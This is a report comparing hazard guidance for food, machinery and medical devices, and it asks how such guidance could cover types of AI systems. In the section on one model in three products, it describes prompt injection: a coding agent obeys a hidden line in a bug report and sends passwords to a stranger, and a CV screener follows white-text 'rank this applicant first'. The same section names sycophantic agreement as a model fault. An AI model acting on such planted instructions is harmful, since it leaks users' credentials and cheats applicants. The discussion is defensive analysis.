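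The International Dairy Foods Association, a trade body, challenged two of FDA's hazard listings for dairy (IDFA, 2024). It argued that *Staphylococcus aureus* is not a risk in hard cheese, because the starter culture outcompetes the bacterium if the cheese is acidic enough, and the bacterium is unlikely to produce toxin at cool ageing temperatures. It also objected to the listing of drug residues for every dairy product, because the industry and regulators already test so much milk.

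The dairy companies wanted some hazards removed from the list, but they asked FDA to add several bacteria for processed cheese and a mould toxin for raw milk. They also found a weakness in FDA's practice of listing only the most common bacterium when the same treatment kills the others. Some factories treat food with high pressure instead of heat, and *E. coli* can survive this better than *Salmonella* or *Listeria*, so a process designed around those two might leave *E. coli* alive.

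The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, wanted FDA to add opiates on poppy seeds to its hazard list. Poppy seeds contain almost no opiates, but they can pick up morphine and codeine from the rest of the plant during harvesting. CSPI (2024) cited at least 19 deaths in the United States from contaminated seeds or tea made from them. It also cited a laboratory study in which tea made from a kilogram of seeds could yield 2,788 mg of morphine. That is about 4,000 times the 0.7 mg dose that European experts said should cause no adverse effects in a 70 kg adult.

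After 19 deaths, a seed company could hardly call brewing tea from poppy seeds unforeseeable, even if it does not sell them for that purpose and few people use as much as a kilogram in baking. The European Commission had already recommended controls in 2014, including washing the seeds and choosing varieties with less opiate. The case for adding this hazard looks stronger than for some of the marks already in the tables.

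These disputes would be easier to settle if FDA gave a reason for each mark, as both industry groups asked it to do. The new draft has some explanatory footnotes and a general account of how FDA compiled the tables, but it does not give the evidence for each entry or name the experts. A dairy company that disagrees with a mark therefore has to guess FDA's reasons for it.

### Ten years as a draft

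FDA has not finalised Appendix 1. It accepted comments on the revised draft until August 2024, and its list of food safety rules and guidance, *FSMA Rules & Guidance for Industry*, still showed the appendix as a draft in September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *A Decade Into Food Safety Rules, FDA Is Still Writing Its Chemical* (2026) reported in November that the guidance's chapter on chemical hazards had just come out and six other chapters were still to come.

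The draft has had some influence even though FDA's page for the guidance is marked "Not for implementation". Soon after the revision, Penn State Food Safety (2024), a university blog, reported that the industry's main training course would adopt the new appendix in its next edition, so a company can encounter the list in training and during inspections.

FDA has finished guidance on narrower subjects. It has had final guidance on fish hazards since at least 2011. In August 2026, FDA (2026) announced final guidance for ready-to-eat fresh-cut produce. That was nearly eight years after the first draft, according to Salem in *FDA finalizes long-awaited fresh-cut produce guidance as outbreaks put prevention in focus*. The final version covers less than the draft but gives much more detail on controls. Salem notes that the detail could give inspectors a clearer benchmark, which is what the food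 companies feared from Appendix 1.

### Type A, B and C standards for machinery

Standards bodies divide machinery safety standards into three types, so that a committee writing about one machine does not have to start from nothing.

*Type A* standards set out general principles for all machinery. The main one is ISO 12100, which explains how to assess and reduce risk. An annex gives examples of hazards in ten groups, including mechanical, electrical and thermal hazards, noise and vibration. The list is a useful set of prompts, but it is the same for every type of machine.

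*Type B* standards deal with one aspect of safety or one kind of protective device that many machines share. For example, ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and ISO 13857 gives the distances that keep people's limbs out of danger. An adult can get a finger through a guard opening 12 to 20 mm wide, so the dangerous part must be at least 120 mm behind the guard. The committee could write one rule for all machines because this distance depends on the length of people's fingers.

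There are hundreds of *type C* standards, each covering one kind of machine or a group of similar machines. They are the closest equivalent to hazard guidance for a type of AI system. A type C standard normally identifies the machine's significant hazards, sets requirements for dealing with them and states how to verify that a particular machine meets those requirements.

ISO 12100 sorts machine hazards into tiers, as the food regulation does for food. A *relevant hazard* is one that is present at the machine or associated with it. A *significant hazard* is a relevant hazard that requires the designer to take specific action. In food, FDA's experts suggest the foreseeable hazards and each factory decides which need controls, whereas for a machine with a type C standard, the standard's committee has already made much of the decision about which hazards need action.

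### Industrial robots under ISO 10218

ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, is the type C standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them in a production line or build a complete robot cell. The standard covers installation separately because a robot arm can be used for many jobs, and its maker cannot know whether the customer will fit it with a soft gripper or a knife.

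In simplified form, the standard treats hazards like this:

| Significant hazard | Requirement | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| The arm crushes someone who is programming it at close range | In the reduced-speed manual mode, the arm moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the person holds a switch in its middle position | Measure the speed, then release the switch and squeeze it hard to check that the arm stops both times |
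| Someone walks into the cell while the robot is working | A gate or sensor stops the robot before the person can reach it | Measure how long the robot takes to stop and check the distance |
| A colleague restarts the robot while someone is still inside | The reset control is outside the cell, where the user can see that nobody is in danger | Inspect the position of the control and test it |

The switch in the first row has three positions because a frightened person may either let go or clench their hand. The committee knew this, but a new robot company might not have thought of it. The company also gets a test it can run in an afternoon. Appendix 1 offers neither this kind of knowledge nor a test. The food alliance asked FDA to suggest controls for each listed hazard, but FDA did not add them to the tables.

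The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011. In the meantime, companies began to use robots that work beside people without a fence, and ISO published a separate specification for them in 2016. It included limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, based on a study of pain in 100 adult volunteers. The new edition incorporates that material and adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can defeat the first control in the table.

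When a type C standard departs from the general standards, its provisions take precedence for machines designed and built to it. For example, under ISO 13849-1, a type B standard, designers estimate a risk and work out from it how reliable a safety control must be. ISO 10218, a type C standard, specifies the reliability of particular robot functions, so two robot makers do not arrive at different answers for the same stop function. In the EU, a type C standard can also give a presumption of conformity with the law, as *Who would write the guidance and keep it current* explains.

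The precedence applies only to what the type C standard covers. Part 2 of ISO 10218 leaves out hazards of the work the robot does, such as laser radiation or welding smoke. A company that builds a robot welding cell has to look for those hazards in other standards and in its own risk assessment under ISO 12100. The robot committee's exclusion is much like FDA's removal of the process tables.

### What makes a hazard list work

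Food and machinery are favourable cases for hazard lists, and four features help explain why. AI systems have some of them only in part.

Types of food and machinery change slowly. Bread in 2026 has much the same hazards as bread in 2016, which is one reason a draft can stay useful for ten years. But the 2024 tables use information only up to 2022 and leave out some newer ingredients, such as pea protein and egg-white protein made with yeast. There were 14 years between editions of the robot standard, and a separate specification had to fill the gap. A developer may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year. A list for chatbots would therefore have to describe hazards that are likely to outlast a model, such as users' growing dependence on a companion chatbot, and someone would have to check regularly whether those hazards still applied.

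The hazards on a good list also have causes that products share. *Salmonella* behaves the same way whichever company owns the factory, and a robot arm can crush a hand whoever wrote its software. FDA gave up on listing hazards by type of food where the cause depends on the individual factory. AI scribes share some causes of error because they rely on language models that can omit or invent things, but a fault in how one scribe writes to one hospital's records may occur nowhere else. The shared causes are also less constant than physical ones. Boiling caramel always kills *Listeria*, whereas a change in training can remove a chatbot's recurring fault or bring it back.

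People who write hazard lists use incident data to decide which hazards matter. FDA's experts could draw on outbreaks, recalls and company reports, and a laboratory can often identify the bacterium that made a patient ill. No laboratory test can show that a chatbot's advice caused someone to stop taking a medicine, so people writing a hazard list for AI would have to rely more on experiments and judgement, at least at first.

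FDA tells factories that they are responsible for identifying any hazard associated with their product or process, even if the guidance does not mention it. A large outbreak in the summer of 2026 shows why. The parasite *Cyclospora* made almost 13,000 people ill and killed two, and the outbreak was associated with iceberg lettuce, according to *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce* (Beach, 2026). Appendix 1 has a mark for parasites in its row for whole vegetables but not in its row for fresh-cut vegetables. A footnote links the mark mainly to fresh herbs, but also to other produce from areas where the parasite is present. FDA expects farms to deal with parasites mostly through hygiene and clean water.

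Nobody has shown that a company missed the parasite because of the table, but a lettuce processor that considered only the hazards marked for fresh-cut vegetables would not have been prompted to ask its suppliers about it. Food factories are legally required to look for hazards themselves, and inspectors can ask to see their analysis. Many chatbot developers have no such duty, so a published list could easily become their entire analysis. *How developers would use hazard guidance* covers the general problem of relying too much on checklists.

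## Sample analyses and risk tables for medical devices

An infusion pump pushes fluid, such as a painkiller or liquid food, into a patient at a set rate. Faulty pumps have killed people, so researchers at FDA and the University of Pennsylvania wrote a hazard analysis for an imaginary pump and published it for others to adapt. A food table marks hazards for a factory to consider, while the pump analysis also explains how each hazard arises and what the software has to do about it.

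When FDA creates a new legal type of medical device, it publishes a short table of the risks to health and the measures against each one. Several of these types are AI software.

### Pumps that kept failing in the same ways

From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, including many injuries and deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), 14 of these were Class I, the most serious category, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, where the harm is usually temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

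The FDA concluded that many of the reported events were related to poor design and engineering, though user error may have caused some. On one pump, the software occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn a 10 into a 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Other pumps failed to sound an alarm or caught fire.

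Until then, FDA had mostly dealt with such faults one at a time, and it admitted that this had not worked. The same problems recurred across manufacturers and pump types. Shared guidance is most useful in this situation because a manufacturer can learn from a competitor's accident.

In 2010 the FDA wrote to every infusion pump manufacturer, offered to check their software code for errors before formal review, and issued draft guidance. It also encouraged manufacturers to join the Generic Infusion Pump project, which it had been running with outside researchers since at least 2007.

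### An air bubble, from cause to test

The project began with pumps for patient-controlled analgesia, which deliver a painkiller at a low background rate and let the patient press a button for an extra dose. In *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*, Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007) describe drawing a diagram of the pump, its tubing, the patient and the caregiver, and listing what could go wrong with each. They also consulted safety standards and a published evaluation of pumps. They listed the hazards of all infusion pumps first, then those specific to small pumps, and finally those specific to painkiller pumps, so that a team working on another kind of pump could reuse part of the list.

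One hazard is an air bubble in the tubing, which can kill a patient. Air can get in when someone changes the fluid reservoir, or when a pet chews the tube. The pump therefore needs a sensor to detect the bubble, and it has to stop before the bubble reaches the patient. The researchers expressed this as a requirement:

*T* < *V* / (*S* × (1 + *e*))

Here *T* is the time the pump takes to stop, *V* is the volume of the tubing, *S* is the pump's top speed and *e* is the possible error in that speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tubing holds 0.55 ml and the top speed is 0.05 ml per second, give or take 10%. The pump might run at 0.055 ml per second, so the bubble could reach the patient in 10 seconds. Ignoring the 10% error would give 11 seconds. The requirement has to hold even for the smallest tubing that anyone could fit.

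Next, the researchers modelled the pump's software as a set of states, such as "stopped", "started" and "alarming", and the events that move the pump from one state to another. They rewrote the requirement as a property of the model: whenever the air reading is above the limit, the alarm is active and the pump's speed is zero. A program called a model checker can then search every state the model can reach for one that violates this property. It might find that the pump does not respond to a bubble that arrives during an extra dose.

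The last step is to test real pumps. A program steps through the model and records sequences of inputs with the correct response to each. The manufacturer gives its own pump the same inputs and looks for differences. The researchers had not yet generated these tests in 2007. *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2009) contains the sample hazard analysis, but testing real pumps was still only planned when it was published.

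They analyzed overdoses in the same way. The table compares the two hazards and gives examples of the assumptions and tests that follow from each requirement.

| | Air bubble | Overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone changes the reservoir, or a pet chews the tubing | The patient presses the button too often |
| Requirement | The pump stops before the bubble can travel the length of the tubing | The pump gives an extra dose only if the total stays within the maximum and enough time has passed since the last one |
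| Assumption | The sensor is at the pump's end of the tubing | The caregiver has entered the right drug concentration |
| Test | Simulate air during an extra dose and time how long the pump takes to stop | Press the button a minute too early and check that nothing comes out |

### What the example gives a manufacturer

A hazard list for this pump could be just "air bubble" and "overdose". Any competent pump engineer already knows both are dangerous, so the rest of the analysis is more valuable than the list.

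Knowing the causes helps the manufacturer decide where to put a control. A pump cannot detect that a cat has bitten its tubing, but it can detect the air that gets in. The same sensor detects air from loose connections, so the manufacturer does not have to predict every way a cat might damage the tubing.

The assumptions help the manufacturer see when the analysis does not fit its product. The bubble formula, for example, uses the volume of the whole tube. If a manufacturer puts the sensor halfway along, the bubble has half as far to travel, so the pump has half as long to stop. The overdose rule can also fail. If a nurse loads a solution ten times stronger than the one she enters, the pump can stay within both limits and still deliver a fatal dose, so this mistake needs a separate control.

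A manufacturer can copy the requirements into its specification and run the tests on a prototype. The requirements describe what the pump must do but not how, so the manufacturer can use different hardware. For example, a pump may detect a blockage from the pressure in the tube or from the current its motor draws.

Arney and colleagues thought the best way to show that their requirements were complete was to build a working pump from them, because building usually exposes gaps. Even so, the project's website, the University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, does not claim that the material is complete or correct. It offers the material for academic research and leaves manufacturers responsible for checking their own products.

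This analysis also takes a lot of work. The researchers acknowledged that they could not repeat it for every device on the market and hoped that manufacturers would learn to do it themselves. FDA staff later published a hazard analysis for a generic insulin pump, but the University of Pennsylvania lists only these two models. A public body that wanted sample analyses for types of AI system would probably have to start with a few that are common and dangerous.

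### The 2014 guidance for infusion pumps

FDA issued its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. In 2010 it had intended to require the recommendations or a reasonable equivalent, but the final document was still non-binding.

FDA recommends that each manufacturer submit a *safety assurance case*, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that the pump never delivers a dangerous air bubble, and the evidence might be the stopping times from a thousand trials. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, for instance because the trials used the smallest tubing and the highest speed. FDA also suggests checking that every hazardous situation has at least one control and that someone has verified each control in the finished design.

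The guidance names four broad hazards for the manufacturer to address:

- delivering the right drug at the wrong time, in the wrong amount or to the wrong place;
- delivering the wrong drug;
- contamination;
- injuries such as burns, cuts and electric shocks.

Eight further tables list more specific hazards and their possible causes, sorted by source, such as software, the environment or the user. Many of the causes involve ordinary human behaviour. For example, nurses may ignore a pump's warnings because they appear too often, or staff may work around dose limits that poorly fit a patient's treatment. FDA treats the user, the patient and the hospital's network as parts of the pump system, so a manufacturer cannot exclude these problems from its analysis as user error.

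FDA's sample tables list possible causes of each hazard but not how the device must respond. For example, one table lists a poorly sealed fluid path as a possible cause of air in the line, but the manufacturer has to work out how fast the pump must stop. FDA describes the tables as examples of how to do an analysis and expects each manufacturer to look for further hazards in its own design.

The tables also use the term "hazard" inconsistently. For example, one row lists a software runtime error as a hazard, and the next lists it as a cause of "system malfunction". A manufacturer that copied both rows into its records would count the same fault twice.

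### Whether pumps became safer

It has not been established whether manufacturers used the sample analysis in their own products, or whether the analysis or the guidance reduced recalls and injuries.

There are some signs that people used parts of this work. FDA based some of its 2014 advice on safety cases it had already reviewed, so some manufacturers must have submitted them before the guidance was final, though they could have written them without looking at the generic pump. CHI+MED's *Infusion pumps* describes how researchers on medical device interfaces built a generic user interface for the project and used it to analyse the hazards of commercial pump software. Using related methods, the researchers found safety problems in pumps already on sale, and they report that regulators and hospitals use the results to raise awareness. According to Masci's *A preliminary hazard analysis for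 the GIP number entry software*, the design errors often apply to other machines, such as ventilators.

To test whether the sample analysis helped, a study could compare manufacturers that used it with similar ones that did not, and count the hazards each group missed. This would be better than comparing recalls before and after 2010, which would not settle the question. FDA introduced the draft guidance, the offer to check code and the campaign to inform users at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which had worked. It also reminded manufacturers of their duty to report accidents, so reports could have increased even as the pumps got safer.

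### How a new type of device gets a risk table

American law puts medical devices into three classes. A new type of device starts in class III, which has the strictest requirements, even if it poses little risk. Its manufacturer can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class through a procedure called *De Novo* classification.

If FDA agrees, it names a generic type of device and identifies the risks to health and the measures that would mitigate them. For class II devices, it makes these measures legally binding as *special controls*. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) explains that a competitor with a similar product can then use a less burdensome procedure, known as 510(k), instead of requesting a new classification. The competitor must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the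 market and comply with the special controls.

FDA's risk tables are therefore hazard guidance with legal force, although they are very short. One of them covers software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR, a system for primary care clinics. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease, without a doctor's help. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces FDA's decision summary, which contains this table, here slightly simplified:

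| Risk to health | Mitigation measures |
|---|---|
| A false positive leads to unnecessary medical procedures | Clinical testing; software checks and hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
| A false negative delays further examination or treatment | The same measures, plus labelling |
| The operator fails to provide images of good enough quality | Labelling; training; tests of how well people use the system |

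The company's clinical trial gave FDA evidence on all three risks. IDx recruited people with no experience of eye photography and trained them for four hours. Among the patients whose results could be fully analysed, the software found 173 of the 198 with the disease (87.4%), missing 25, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). FDA regarded false negatives as the main risk, but accepted that risk partly because the disease progresses slowly and repeat screening would give clinics another chance to find it.

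Poor image quality was also a hazard, because it prevented the software from giving a result for 38 patients, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would have missed the disease in those ten. The label therefore tells clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist.

Many of the measures in the table are tests. They measure how often false negatives happen, so that FDA can keep a poor product off the market, but they do not make false negatives less likely. Training and labelling affect what happens in the clinic, but they depend on people following instructions. FDA leaves the design of the algorithm to the manufacturer.

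### What later products inherit

Section 886.1100 of the federal medical device regulations sets out the special controls for this type, which it calls a "retinal diagnostic software device". Manufacturers must base their software checks on "a comprehensive hazard analysis", according to *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the regulations. The short risk table therefore does not replace their own search for hazards.

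Some of the other controls closely resemble what IDx had already done. The company had 24 people photographed ten times each, using three operators and two cameras, to see whether the results changed. The regulation now requires every manufacturer to measure how much its results vary with the user and the camera. It also requires a training programme, and a protocol for deciding which technical changes could significantly affect safety.

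Other companies have since brought products to market under the same regulation, so they did not have to persuade FDA to create a new device type. FDA cleared Eyenuk's product in August 2020 (Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces the letter) and AEYE Health's in November 2022.

The regulation does not set a minimum accuracy, and two companies selling the same type of product aimed at different levels of safety. IDx had to exceed 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software finds) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* gives AEYE Health's targets as 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. AEYE Health's product exceeded both, with about 93% and 91%. The committee behind a machinery standard would often try to prevent such differences in targets by setting the number itself.

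FDA wrote the risk table after reviewing a product for diabetic retinopathy, but its definition of the device type covers software that screens for any retinal disease. A detached retina can cause blindness within days, so a second screening might come too late for a missed case. A manufacturer of software for that condition would need its own clinical data and should not assume that FDA's reasons for accepting false negatives still apply.

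### Hazards from updates and over-reliance

FDA has listed hazards for other software that matter even more for AI products that change often or persuade people. The radiology order in the Federal Register covers a type that began with Caption Health's software for estimating how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. FDA classified it in 2023 and published the order in June 2026. The manufacturer can agree a plan for future changes with FDA in advance, and two of the three risks in the table come from those changes:

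- an update makes the software less accurate;
- users misunderstand what has changed, and so misuse the software or give the wrong treatment.

The controls include testing each kind of planned change, assessing its risks and giving users a version history. FDA thus treats an update itself as a source of hazards, even under a plan the agency has approved.

FDA lists misinterpreting the result or relying on it too much as a risk of software that looks for irregular heartbeats. A user might ignore acute symptoms because the software found nothing wrong, or stop treatment for a chronic heart condition. FDA's measures against this risk are labelling and tests of how people use the product.

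FDA can revise a risk table before it becomes final. When it reclassified certain devices for examining skin lesions in March 2026, it considered public comments on the proposal and updated the list of risks (Federal Register).

### Generative AI for mental health

On 6 November 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, such as "AI therapists". *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that members seemed shocked by some of FDA's questions and were at times lost for words. *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (ICT&health, 2025) mentions three of their concerns: people's susceptibility to what an AI system tells them, the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use.

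The meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee covered only part of the market for AI mental health tools. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices under discussion as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, among other medical purposes. The chair said at the start that the committee would not focus on widely available generative AI tools (FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools (Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*).

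Suppose two companies build apps on the same language model. One advertises its app as a treatment for depression and the other as a friend who is always available. Lonely and depressed people use both apps and have much the same conversations with them. FDA's risk table for AI therapists would apply to the first app, but the second company could say that it does not sell a medical device. Hazard guidance that did not depend on medical claims could cover both.

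The table would also be harder to write for a chatbot, because a chatbot can write almost anything and nobody can list all its wrong answers. The retinal software can give only three results (disease, no disease or unusable images), so the ways it can go wrong are easy to list.

Some hazards would still fit FDA's format. Testers can measure how often a chatbot fails to recognise that a user is suicidal, using conversations for which clinicians have agreed on the right answer. Each failure is a false negative, like a missed case of retinopathy, and the company could report the rate with a confidence interval.

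These device analyses are less suited to the effects of long-term use. Over a six-month conversation, a user may gradually stop seeing friends or a therapist, and testing the replies one by one would not reveal this because each might look sensible. IDx could test its software in a single visit per patient, whereas the maker of an AI therapist would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use it. FDA's measures against over-reliance on heart software also look weak here, because a warning label would have to counteract hours of friendly conversation.

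FDA's approach to planned updates seems more promising, provided the company controls the updates. If a company rents a general-purpose model from another developer, that developer may change the model without any plan. The company would have to stay on one version or repeat its tests after every change.

The method used for the generic pump could help check the ordinary software around a language model. For example, an AI therapist app might have a detector for suicidal messages and a rule that the app must show a crisis line and alert a clinician whenever the detector flags one. A model checker could check whether the app always follows that rule, including when the user closes the window or loses the connection, but it could not show that the detector detects every suicidal message. The pump model had the same limit because it assumed that the air sensor worked. However, engineers can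 test an air sensor on a bench with bubbles of every relevant size, while there is no comparable set of all the ways a person might say that they want to die.

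## What counts as a type of AI system

The FDA's authority over devices depends on medical claims, so one of its device types could include an app sold as a treatment for depression but exclude a nearly identical app sold as a friend. A public body writing hazard guidance for AI would instead group products together because one document would help all their makers.

A group of systems is a useful type if its members share hazards and controls closely enough for common guidance to help. One can test this by giving the hazard analysis of one member to a team that is building another. If the team can reuse most of the rows, including the controls, the group works as a type. If it can reuse only headings such as "inaccurate output", the group is too broad. A group can also be too narrow. Guidance for companion chatbots that speak Welsh might fit them perfectly, but perhaps only a few companies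 would use it.

### Six ways to sort AI systems

The most obvious way to sort AI systems is by technique, such as language models or image classifiers. Systems that share a technique often fail for the same reasons. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that accuracy and bias standards for chatbots or translation services may not suit image recognition in self-driving cars. But technique is a poor guide to what harm a failure will cause or how severe it will be. A made-up detail may improve a bedtime story but ruin a prescription. In an example from OCC (2026), a framework from the regulator of US national banks, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

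*Function* is what the system does, such as transcribing speech or ranking a list. Systems with the same function share some hazards across settings, but often need different controls. For example, a transcription system can mishear a name in a courtroom or a clinic. An employer that ranks job applicants may need an appeals procedure, but a music service doesn't need one for ranking songs, because a bad choice wastes only a few minutes of the listener's time.

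Sorting AI systems by *intended purpose* works better. Two CV screeners from rival companies can both reject a qualified applicant for many of the same reasons, so their makers could share much of a hazard analysis. But the provider describes the purpose, so a company may be able to change its product's type by advertising it differently.

Products in one *sector* tend to share laws and regulators more than hazards. A hospital may have an AI scribe, software that reads scans and a system that plans nurses' shifts, and a hazard analysis of one would be of little use for the others. The OCC's framework covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service together, so it leaves bank examiners to tailor their work to each use.

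*Users* matter because some are easier to harm. A child is more likely than an adult to believe a chatbot that says it loves them. But children use games, homework tools and AI companions, and a single set of guidance for all of these would mostly be about children. It makes more sense to cover children within the guidance for each type. Sorting by users also overlooks people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV it screens.

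The last basis is *freedom to act*, meaning what a system can reach and what it can do without anyone's approval. An agent that can delete files may delete the wrong ones whether it works for a programmer or an accountant, and backups and narrow permissions help in both cases. This basis works well for agents but badly for companion chatbots, many of which can only talk.

Intended purpose comes closest to fully passing the test, so it is the best starting point for defining a type. Specifying who uses the system and how freely it can act can then refine the type.

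### One model in three products

Suppose three companies rent the same general-purpose model. One gives it a name, a personality and a memory, and sells it as a companion. Another lets it read a customer's code, run commands and change files. The third has it read CVs and give each applicant a score out of 100. The model has four faults that are common in language models, and each fault has different effects in each product.

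| Fault in the model | Companion chatbot | Coding agent | CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees too readily | Supports a user's plan to stop taking a medicine | Accepts a programmer's wrong guess about a bug and rewrites code that worked | Little effect, because applicants can't argue with it |
| It makes things up | "Remembers" a conversation that never happened | Adds a software package that doesn't exist, whose name an attacker can then register | Credits an applicant with a degree |
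| It obeys instructions hidden in what it reads | Little effect, unless it reads web pages or strangers' messages | Follows a line in a bug report and sends passwords to a stranger | Gives top marks to a CV that contains "rank this applicant first" in white text |
| It has picked up stereotypes from its training data | Talks down to some users | Little effect on most code | Scores women lower for engineering jobs |

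These faults come from the model, so its developer could reduce them for all three products at once. Other hazards come from the product. The companion's maker may have it send a sad message whenever a user stays away for a day. The coding agent may have permission to delete a live database. The CV screener may reject everyone who scores below 60 before a person reads their CV, including an applicant who lost marks for a year she spent in hospital. A better model would still send the sad messages and might make them more persuasive.

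Even when a hazard starts in the model, the product affects how much harm it does. Suppose a model follows one hidden instruction in 200. A CV screener built on it can only produce a score, so a successful hidden instruction gets someone an interview that another applicant deserved. A coding agent built on the same model has access to passwords, and an attacker who plants 200 false bug reports has about a 63% chance that at least one will work (1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰). Keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach would protect the customer sooner than waiting for a better model.

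The controls have even less in common. A programmer can review a coding agent's changes before accepting them, but nobody can approve a companion chatbot's replies before the user sees them. A filter that blocked any talk of killing children might seem sensible for a companion, but it would interfere with ordinary programming work, where to "kill a child process" means to stop a program that another program started.

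A shared model is therefore a weak basis for defining a type. The three companies could share the first column of the table, but each would have to work out its own harms and most of its controls. Two makers of CV screeners could share most of the last column even if they used different models. The example is invented, so it can't show how much real products overlap. Before committing to a type, a public body could measure this overlap by asking two companies to analyse their products separately and counting the hazards that appear in both analyses.

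### Three schemes in use

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment, which covers CV screening. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect the classification, so a CV screener stays on the list even if a recruiter confirms each score. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) adds examples of systems that should or should not count as high-risk.

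Annex III determines which providers have the duties for high-risk systems. It does not describe what tends to go wrong with each use, and makers of CV screeners face the same general requirements as makers of exam-marking software. Annex III does not list companion chatbots, but according to Mills, the lighter duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine has applied since August 2026.

Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for developers of the underlying models. A developer chooses one of three types of model (specialised, general-purpose or frontier) and one of four kinds of release (open, restricted, closed or for research), and receives a list of recommended practices. The kind of release matters mainly because it affects which controls the developer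 can use. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it can't in practice shut down the systems that other people build with them.

All three products in the example would get the same guidance, because they contain the same model. Partnership on AI leaves the risks of particular uses to the companies that build on the model. Its top category, frontier models, also now includes many models. One sign of a frontier model is that the provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the world. This was more distinctive when the guidance was written, while Google's chatbot was still called Bard, than in 2026, when the leading models routinely work as agents.

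The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An *overlay* is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In October 2026, NIST changed the project's name but not the systems it covers, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

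The overlays are not ready. In an outline for the predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first drafts by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The project page, updated in October, still listed only a concept paper and the outline. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources. Organisations will be free to adopt as many of NIST's suggestions as they like.

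The outline has two worked uses, predicting when machinery will break down and screening CVs. They can reasonably be grouped together for security, because an attacker could tamper with the data in either system and both need to limit people and programs to the access they require. Discrimination is a concern only for CV screening, because the other system assesses machines rather than people. Whether two products belong to one type thus depends partly on which harms the guidance covers. NIST's broad types may be good enough for security, but guidance on people's health and rights would need narrower ones.

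| Product | Annex III | Partnership on AI | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Not a listed use | Depends on the model and its release | Generative assistant |
| Coding agent | Not a listed use | The same as for the companion | Single agent or group of agents |
| CV screener | High-risk, under employment | The same as for the companion | Predictive AI, plus generative AI if it uses a language model |

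The schemes cover companion chatbots least well. NIST's overlays would help protect a user's messages from theft, but no scheme has a category for products that people come to depend on emotionally.

### General-purpose models and risk assessment

A conventional risk assessment starts from a particular use. For each hazardous situation, the maker uses a matrix of severity and likelihood to judge whether the risk is tolerable. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that this method fails for general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose, or only a very general one. Their example is GPT-4, which its developers trained to predict the next word in a text. An assessor would have to anticipate everything people might do with it.

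The risk from a hazard such as "the model states something false" depends on the product. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a matrix in which severity can be negligible, moderate or significant. In a pub quiz, the harm from a false statement is negligible. In an app that advises on drug doses, it could be significant, the level that includes permanent injury and death. The likelihood of a false statement also varies, since some questions are harder than others, so an average rating would be wrong for both products.

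Without a particular use to assess, people fall back on generic risks such as hate speech or leaks of personal data. Pouget and Zuhdi doubt that anyone can turn these into reliable, verifiable practices without more concrete scenarios. Much of the work then passes to the companies that build on the model, which are poorly placed to do it because safety standards typically assume that a developer controls the data, the design and the tests. A company that rents a model may have no control over how it was trained.

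GPT-4 is long out of date, but the argument has become stronger as single models have taken on more jobs. It has limits, though, because some hazards, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, are severe in any product. A developer can test for those without knowing which products will contain the model. EU law allows for this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

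The argument applies more to models than to products. A CV screener has a narrow purpose even if the model inside it does not. The hard case is a general assistant, a finished product without a narrow purpose. One person may use it for company, coding and sorting job applications in the same afternoon.
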